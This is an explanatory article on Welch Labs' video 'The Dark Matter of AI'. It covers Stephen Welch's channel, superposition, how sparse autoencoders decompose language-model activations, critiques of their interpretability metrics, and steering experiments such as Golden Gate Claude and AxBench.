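# The Welch Labs video "The Dark Matter of AI" and what sparse autoencoders can show about language models

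## The video, its maker and the ideas it starts from

Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) is a 24-minute YouTube video about what goes on inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Stephen Welch published it on his Welch Labs channel on 23 December 2024. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out how it produces its outputs. The main tool in the video is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to split those numbers into pieces a person can read.

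Welch took his title from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who used "dark matter" to describe features that researchers believe a language model contains but have not managed to extract. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about San Francisco". Olah was drawing a comparison with astronomy, in which astronomers infer from gravity that the universe holds far more matter than they can see.

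### Stephen Welch and his channel

Welch has engineering degrees from Georgia Tech and UC Berkeley, and he built neural networks for industry before he made videos about them for a living. He led machine learning at Autonomous Fusion, a self-driving startup in Atlanta. Later he ran data science at Mariner, a firm that uses neural networks to spot manufacturing defects, while teaching a graduate class in machine learning and computer vision at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. His guest biography for the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021) also credits him with a crash-detection algorithm that was running in over a million vehicles.

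He has told the story of the channel's start in two slightly different ways. In The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, an interview for a mathematics site's series on video channels, he says he started in 2014. He was frustrated with the available explanations of neural networks, made his own, and woke the next morning to a thousand views. On the podcast, he says he started in 2013, when he was watching Henry Reich's physics channel MinutePhysics and wondering why nobody did the same for machine learning, and that it took most of a week to reach a thousand views. In both accounts, he started with neural networks. The earliest videos in the channel's listing are the seven parts of "Neural Networks Demystified", none longer than eight minutes. Series on imaginary numbers, machine vision and self-driving cars came later.

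Welch made videos as a sideline for years. SuperDataScience's *Building Machine Autonomy With Neural Networks* (2019) put the channel at about 200,000 subscribers. By the 2021 episode it had over 300,000, although Welch said then that his job had left him little time for videos. He later told The Aperiodical that he had gone full time "just last year", with a couple of freelancers to help. The interview is undated, but in it he also describes his Euler's formula video, from the second half of 2024, as last year's work. He therefore gave the interview in 2025 and went full time in 2024, so "The Dark Matter of AI" comes from about his first year of full-time video work.

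Welch describes his audience as keen high-school students, college students and anyone else with some technical background. He aims to make one video a month, about twenty minutes long, and builds each around the clearest and most compelling question he can find. He spends much of his research time on the history of the subject. His videos mix overhead shots of his hand drawing with digital animation. According to The Aperiodical, he makes them partly out of a grudge, because college nearly put him off mathematics by teaching what he calls, in a phrase from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a "dry technical husk". On the 2021 podcast he argued that an esoteric topic needs a good story as much as any other.

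This is a good way to teach, but it favours a single line of explanation over the disagreements among researchers. There have been many about sparse autoencoders, which is one reason to compare the video with the papers.

At the time of the interview, Welch was also writing a book on AI, due that December. In July 2025, the popular mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown published his guest video *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, so at least one better-known peer thought well of his explanations of AI.

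### From AlexNet to language models

The video has a direct forerunner in Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024), published on 1 July 2024. It is about AlexNet, the image-recognition network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The previous year's winner had relied on visual features that experts designed by hand, whereas AlexNet learned its own from data. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with roughly 60,000 in LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s. It performed much better than the previous winner, but nobody had written down what its learned features were.

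With image models, though, researchers can learn a fair amount by looking at what the units respond to. AlexNet's first layer detects edges and blobs of colour, and some units much deeper in the network respond to faces, even though no one programmed the network to progress from one to the other. Researchers can also generate a synthetic picture that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible and see what it resembles. Near its output, AlexNet turns each image into a list of 4,096 numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists.

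The same video mentions Anthropic's attempts to do something comparable for language. Welch Labs listed Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity", a 2024 report on extracting features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, as "Great LLM Explainability work" in the video's description. Welch therefore knew the research at the centre of "The Dark Matter of AI" nearly six months before he published that video. Between the two videos, he covered neural scaling laws, Kepler and Schrödinger's equation.

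### Inside Gemma

The account of the video's contents here rests on time-stamped third-party notes, which run from 1:26 to 9:05 of its 24:09.

Welch presents Olah's dark matter comparison at 1:26, before any technical explanation. At 2:12 he begins to explain the inner workings of Gemma, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "interpretability" may split into several. Each token enters the model as a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's position in the vocabulary. The model multiplies that list by a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, and gets a shorter list in which every entry carries some information. Welch explains this step in a later video, *The most complex model we actually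 understand* (2025).

The shorter list is the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. A layer is one stage of processing, and the Gemma model in the video has 26 of them. Each contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" a few places back. The multi-layer perceptron block then works on each token's list separately. Neither block replaces the list. Each computes a list of the same length and adds it on. If x₀ is the embedding of a token, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and perceptron blocks of layer l contribute, then the stream after the last layer is

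$$x_{26} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{26} (a_l + m_l)$$

which makes 52 additions in all. From the final list for the last token the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for what comes next.

Because each layer adds to the list, whatever layer 3 contributes is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a later block cancels it. A researcher can stop the computation after any layer and copy the list. They can also alter the list and let the computation continue, and every later layer will then work from the altered version.

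The perceptron blocks are where the neurons sit. An artificial neuron takes a list of inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, which in the plainest case turns negative totals into zero:

$$\text{activation} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

(Gemma's neurons combine two such sums, but the principle is the same.) The idea goes back to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron in 1957. Welch Labs' *ChatGPT is made from 100 million of these [The Perceptron]* (2025), the next video after this one, is about the perceptron.

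Training sets the parameters, which are the weights w and the constant b, and they stay fixed afterward. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, so it changes with the input. The contents of the residual stream are activations too. People say a neuron "fires" on French text when its activation is high for French input and low otherwise.

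At 2:36 Welch discusses instruction tuning. After its main training, a model is called a base model and has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore train it further on examples of how an assistant should reply. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

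This works well enough to turn a text predictor into a product, but the people doing it judge the model by its outputs and don't need to know what changed inside it.

### What it would mean to understand a model

At 3:04, Welch introduces mechanistic interpretability as a line of research that Olah popularised and that teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since advanced. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, by a neuroscientist, traces the field to "Zoom In", a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues.

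The problem is peculiar to this kind of software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts it with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an introduction for general readers, calls models "grown, not built" and points out that whoever has the computer can inspect every neuron and connection, and can watch which neurons become active as the model answers. But people lack a way to interpret all this.

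Olah describes the goal with an analogy from programming. A programmer who has only a program's compiled, machine-readable form can sometimes reconstruct something like its source code. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah proposes doing the same for a network's parameters. In this analogy, neurons correspond to the program's variables, and activations to the contents of its memory as it runs. He also recalls a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research is "bullshit", a claim he thought worth discussing in front of an audience.

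Part of the disagreement is over what should count as success. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a fairly strict standard. They define the field as producing explanations of neural networks that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace how one step causes the next, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. A readable label on some internal number doesn't meet that standard by itself. The label "This unit is about San Francisco" may describe the texts on which the unit is active without showing whether the model uses the unit for anything.

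One small network does come close to meeting it, and Welch devoted most of his December 2025 video to it. The network's task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and his collaborators trained a network on this and then took apart what it had learned. It represents the two inputs as sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. It then multiplies these waves together and in effect applies a school identity,

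$$\cos(x)\cos(y) - \sin(x)\sin(y) = \cos(x+y)$$

so that multiplication yields the sum. Since waves repeat, the wrapping round at twelve comes for free.

The best evidence for this account is an experiment that could have disproved it. In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda describes deleting the parts of the network that the proposed algorithm needs, which ruined the network's performance. Deleting everything else slightly improved it. Nanda had trained the network only to predict well, without specifying that it should use trigonometry.

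Very few explanations of this quality exist for full-size language models. The notes on the 2025 video describe one rare success, in which Anthropic researchers found a clean geometric structure, spread over six dimensions, that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line and decide where to break it. This is one narrow skill among the model's many, and Welch still called the clock-arithmetic network the most complex model "we actually understand".

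Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to make progress with large models before anyone can explain them the way Nanda explained clock arithmetic. At 6:10 Welch raises the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and contrasts them with neurons in vision models that cleanly detect faces or cars. At 6:28 he gives the explanation that an Anthropic team published in 2022, called superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. At 6:56 he introduces sparse autoencoders as the way to separate those features. By 9:05 he has reached steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output, with Claude and Gemma as the examples.

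Gemma was a natural choice for an outsider, because Google DeepMind had released more than 400 trained sparse autoencoders for it that summer under the name Gemma Scope. Training them took about 15% of the computing power used to train the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Its researchers also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, as much data as a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Very few people outside a large company could pay for that. Because the finished autoencoders are free to download, a student or a video maker can look for features in a working language model without training anything.

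## Theory: why one neuron has several meanings and how a sparse autoencoder separates them

At 6:10, Welch raises the problem that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This is easiest to see in a small model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A researcher who sees only that its activation is high can't tell which of the four the model is reading. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and image models have them too. A well-known one in Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

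The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why training would produce neurons with several meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a language model would benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons. Models can give facts about people who are only modestly well known, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would be inactive almost all the time.

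A network can avoid that waste by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Each neuron is then part of many patterns, so it responds to many features.

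The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to earlier work on embeddings. In one of those papers, Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for the separate senses.

### A network small enough to check

In a real language model nobody has a list of the true features, so nobody can check whether the model packs them this way. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented the features. Their toy network receives a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. It must squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

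$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU is the simple function from the previous section that turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature, and Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

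The experimenters varied the importance of the features and, above all, their sparsity. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means features are rarely present.

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When the features were always present, the network used one dimension for each of the five most important and left out the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it also stored extra ones in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important. These formed opposite pairs at first, then more complicated shapes. When five equally important features shared two dimensions and each was present 5% of the time, they formed a regular pentagon.

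### Three features in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easy to follow with three features and two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to superpose them is as an equilateral triangle, that is, as three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

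The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different vectors is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the network stores h = d₁, which is two numbers. Taking the dot product of h with each of the three vectors gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the exact strengths of the three features.

Suppose the first two features are active together, so that h = d₁ + d₂. The readings along d₁ and d₂ are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reading along d₃ is −1, which becomes zero. The result is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which has the right features at half their strength, a loss called interference. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero.

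Whether the triangle is worth it depends on how often features coincide. Let each be active with probability p, independently and always with strength 1. The squared error is 0 when one feature is active, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, always estimating it as its average value p. This gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p).

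| Chance that each feature is active | Expected error with the triangle | Expected error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Interference occurs only when two features are active at once, so the error it causes shrinks roughly with the square of p, whereas the error from ignoring a feature shrinks only in proportion to p. The triangle has the smaller error when p is below one in three, and when p is one in a hundred its error is smaller by a factor of about 65.

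The ReLU also matters because without it the two readings of −0.5 would stay in the output, and even a single active feature would produce an error. That is why the purely linear network that Elhage and colleagues trained for comparison never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Real features aren't independent, and the toy networks tended to put features that never occur together into overlapping directions, where they are unlikely to interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in their language model, where one neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A passage is usually in one language at a time, so these languages can share a neuron with little interference.

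These results don't prove that large models do the same. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less sure that the pentagons will.

### Could a model do without superposition?

Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training language models whose features don't overlap, going as far as models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed the superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

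Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with a model that has a single on/off neuron. The text contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly but has three equally likely candidates the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

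Polysemantic neurons are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point and still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Welch's explanation at 6:28 is reasonable, but polysemantic neurons could exist without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

After that failure, Bricken and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a second network on its activations. If superposition is right, each list of activations is the sum of a few directions from a large, unknown set. Identifying those directions means solving for more unknowns than there are activations, which is manageable only if nearly all the unknowns are zero. The method therefore relies on sparsity, as the theory does.

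The first step is to run the language model on a great deal of text and save its activations at one point. Let x be one such list, with n entries. The SAE's encoder turns it into a much longer list f(x) with M entries, the latents:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of W_enc tests x for one pattern. The constant b_enc sets how strong the match must be before the latent becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

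$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active latents in proportion to their values. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, weighted by λ. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer latents for each token but reconstruct x less accurately.

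The SAE could shrink every latent and lengthen the decoder's columns to match, which would reduce the penalty almost to zero without changing the output. Researchers prevent this by fixing each column's length at 1.

The main SAE that Bricken and colleagues analysed had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and they trained it on 8 billion lists of activations. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 were dead at the end.

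Penalising total activity has a side effect, because it pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active as well as those that ought to be silent. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used a variant called JumpReLU for the SAEs that Google released for Gemma. Every latent has its own threshold θ, which training also adjusts:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

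With a threshold of 0.6, an input of 0.5 becomes 0 and an input of 2 stays at 2. An ordinary ReLU would have kept the 0.5, but in a model with superposition, such a weak signal may well be interference from another feature. The penalty also changes to λ times the *number* of active latents, so each active latent adds λ whatever its value. This makes training harder, because a small change in θ usually leaves that number unchanged and so provides no slope to follow. Lieberum and colleagues therefore had to use an approximate slope.

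Both versions of the loss reward the SAE for rebuilding numbers from few parts, but neither measures whether those parts mean anything. Researchers hope the parts will turn out to be features. Lieberum and colleagues call the parts "latents" to distinguish them from the hoped-for features, a distinction earlier papers often did not make.

### Where the labels come from

A trained SAE's latents have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages on which that latent is most active. Then a person or another language model looks for what the passages have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model for this step, which is what researchers usually do when there are many thousands of latents.

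A polysemantic neuron often seems to have one meaning when researchers look only at the examples that activate it most, because its other meanings appear at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled across the whole range of activations. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 such samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which samples came from latents and which from neurons. A score above 8 meant that a sample was fairly interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a guess.

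Claude also ran an automated version of the test. It wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used only that explanation to predict the latent's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In a related test, Claude used the explanation to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

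The most convincing evidence comes from a few latents studied closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is highly active. The latent doesn't respond to some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic. The most similar neuron responds to assorted non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it.

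Bricken and colleagues then set the latent to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also clamped it at its highest observed value while the model was continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 10. Clamping latents in this way produced text that matched their labels. These interventions are better evidence than a tidy collection of examples, because SAE training uses only the activations, not what the rest of the model does with them. However, the researchers chose these latents because they were easy to analyse. A test for "text about fantasy games" is much harder to write than one for an alphabet.

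### Do readable latents confirm the theory?

SAEs don't prove the superposition theory by finding the sparse, meaningful directions it predicts, because other kinds of structure in the activations could produce the same result.

Activations might instead fall into clumps. K-means clustering chooses a fixed number of centre points and replaces every item with the nearest centre. It amounts to an SAE that can use only one latent at a time, and it doesn't assume that features add up. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small open model, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance in the activations with as many centres as the SAEs had latents. Explained variance is 0% for always guessing the average and 100% for perfect reconstruction. Basic SAEs did about as well, and the better ones often passed 90%. The clusters also looked meaningful on a quick read.

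The first version of that result was more striking, but readers found an error in how it measured explained variance. In a separate attempt on GPT-2, k-means explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%. The SAEs in the original comparison were also probably weak. Good reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence of superposition, although the remaining gap could reflect something that clustering misses.

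A more worrying possibility is that the readable structure comes only from the text, not from what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the latents responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training the language model does add structure.

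In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to several random versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the original embeddings. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with new random numbers each time the token appeared. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to pick out the tokens that activated them.

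On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. But on the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had seen in theirs.

Why would a network that has learned nothing yield readable latents? Suppose that the input is already a sparse sum of directions, x = Σaᵢdᵢ. Multiplying it by any matrix W, random or not, gives

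$$Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W d_i)$$

which is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. Words recur, and most of them are absent from any given sentence, so text has sparse structure before a model does anything with it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause. They also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

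The paper first appeared under the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and some readers took it as a refutation of the whole method. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers consider the results valid but think the automatic labelling partly explains them. Latents that respond to one token are the easiest to describe and score. In one randomly initialized model, a latent was most active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark, but the automatic description was about people or entities with authority over something.

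Heap and colleagues' data support this reading. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider spread of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in the random models they did not. The average score did not reflect that difference. The paper's new title describes a problem with the metrics, which is the claim the experiment supports.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the SAE instead. They used a Gemma model with 26 layers, the same number as the model in the video, and forced the decoder's directions to stay close to their random starting points. The latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 with normal training. These SAEs also scored about as well as normally trained ones at changing one fact about a city without changing others, so even some tests that intervene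 on the model are too easy to pass.

However, "close" is a loose description here. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, which lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, a lot of freedom in a space with over 2,000 dimensions. Freezing the directions completely lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions clearly has an effect, even if the standard scores barely reflect it.

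The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, in 100 dimensions. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

This may help to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, and its SAE had an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights, and got different sets of latents. For example, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. The other models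 they tried showed the same effect. Perhaps SAEs reliably find common features and fill the rest of their latents with whatever happens to reduce the error in that run. If so, they are least reliable for rare features, which are what Olah meant by dark matter.

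## Experiments: what happens when features are turned up or used as detectors

After extracting latents, Welch uses them to steer the model, which also tests their labels. If a label is right, holding its latent at a high value should change the model's text to match the label.

### Trying it on Gemma

A viewer can try this with Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained its SAEs on the attention block's output, the perceptron block's output and the residual stream after both, in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They also covered a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, although many probably overlap, and each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Most SAEs for the smallest model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, but layers 5, 12 and 19 also have versions with about a million.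 A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the newer Gemma 3 models, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

Visitors to Neuronpedia, a public website, can try steering a model. They can search for a word, choose a latent from the results and quickly check its machine-written label by reading the passages that activate it most. They can then set a steering strength and compare the model's ordinary text with the steered text.

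Latent 6820 at layer 18 of the smallest model, in the SAE with 16,000 latents, is a good one to try. The words most closely associated with its direction are forms of "contact" in several languages. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned it up in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the model wrote a sentence that kept repeating "lenses". The link to contact lenses is obvious afterwards, but few people would have predicted it from the label.

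### What clamping changes

If e is the reconstruction error, dⱼ the decoder direction of latent j and b the decoder's constant, then a list of activations x is

$$x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + e$$

To clamp latent i at a value c, researchers replace fᵢ(x) with c and leave everything else alone, including e. Subtracting the old sum from the new one gives

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Clamping therefore moves the activations along a single direction. Suppose a latent never exceeds 8 on ordinary text and a researcher clamps it at 80. The model's later layers then receive x + 80dᵢ on a token where the latent is inactive, and x + 72dᵢ where it is already at 8. Because the reconstruction error e is added back, a mediocre SAE doesn't damage the rest of the activations.

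### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known example, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, one of which was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. This latent also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

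When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then released Golden Gate Claude, a public chatbot with this latent turned up, which mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the subject.

The programming examples are less funny but make better evidence. One latent became active when a short Python function misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It responded to the same slip in two other programming languages, and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. With this latent clamped at three times its maximum, the model continued correct code with an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, it continued the faulty code with the output that a correct version would have produced. (The encoder never produces negative values, but nothing stops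 a researcher from subtracting the direction.)

Another latent responded to functions that add numbers. The researchers clamped it at five times its maximum and asked the model what a program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

These results show that the direction affects the output, since nothing else about the activations changed. They also support the labels, because the test could have shown the labels to be wrong. The researchers chose the labels from passages where the latents were active, then tested them in conversations where the latents were inactive.

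A label can pass this test and still be incomplete. At lower activations, the bridge latent also responds to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The "contact" latent produces "lenses".

Clamping provides less evidence about how the model normally uses a direction. To get interesting results, the researchers usually had to clamp latents to values beyond any they had observed on real text. They suspect this is because related latents are normally active together, whereas clamping raises only one. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated over and over. Even at ten times the maximum, the activations are unlike any that ordinary text produces, so a direction that can force a behaviour at that strength may contribute little to it at normal strength.

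The opposite experiment, setting latents to zero on ordinary text, shows more about how the model behaves in normal use. In two worked examples, the researchers did this to one latent at a time and measured the effect on the model's prediction. The size of the effect correlated at only 0.12 with how active the latent had been, and a highly active latent can make almost no difference to the predicted next word.

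The researchers also compared clamping with a simpler method in seven cases. For each concept, they wrote one or two examples with it and one or two without, then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding that difference to the model's activations worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in five. But they had chosen these cases because clamping worked in them, and they expected other methods to do as well or better with more examples.

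### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger test, which used two layers in each of the instruction-tuned 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, the researchers drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

For the methods that need training data, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 passages containing each concept, and Gemma supplied 72 without it. The data cost less than a cent per concept.

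To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make its replies include the concept. They added a fixed multiple of the latent's direction instead of clamping the latent, which has the same effect wherever the latent is inactive. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that got 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

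The detection test measured how well a method could tell which passages contained a concept. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
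|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

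Prompting, which here meant putting a written request for the concept before the instruction, scored far higher than the other methods on the steering test. SAEs averaged only 0.165. Each reply was marked 0, 1 or 2 on three counts, and its score was the harmonic mean of those marks. That mean is zero if any mark is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so at most about one SAE reply in six scored above zero on all three counts.

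I don't think this undermines the Golden Gate result. Asking works well because language models get a lot of training in doing what people ask, and a direction can have a real effect on the output without being the best way to control it. The test does show how untypical the bridge latent was. Anthropic picked it for its clear meaning, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels at a time and found that the average labelled latent gave poor control over the concept in its label.

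The labels are part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training passages to find the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A suitable latent often existed under a different label. But counting words did just as well, so this test can't show that the latents capture much beyond vocabulary.

The better detectors did not steer better. The reselected latents scored slightly lower at steering than the originals, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, scored lower still. A direction can help detect a concept even if the later layers do not use it to produce that concept.

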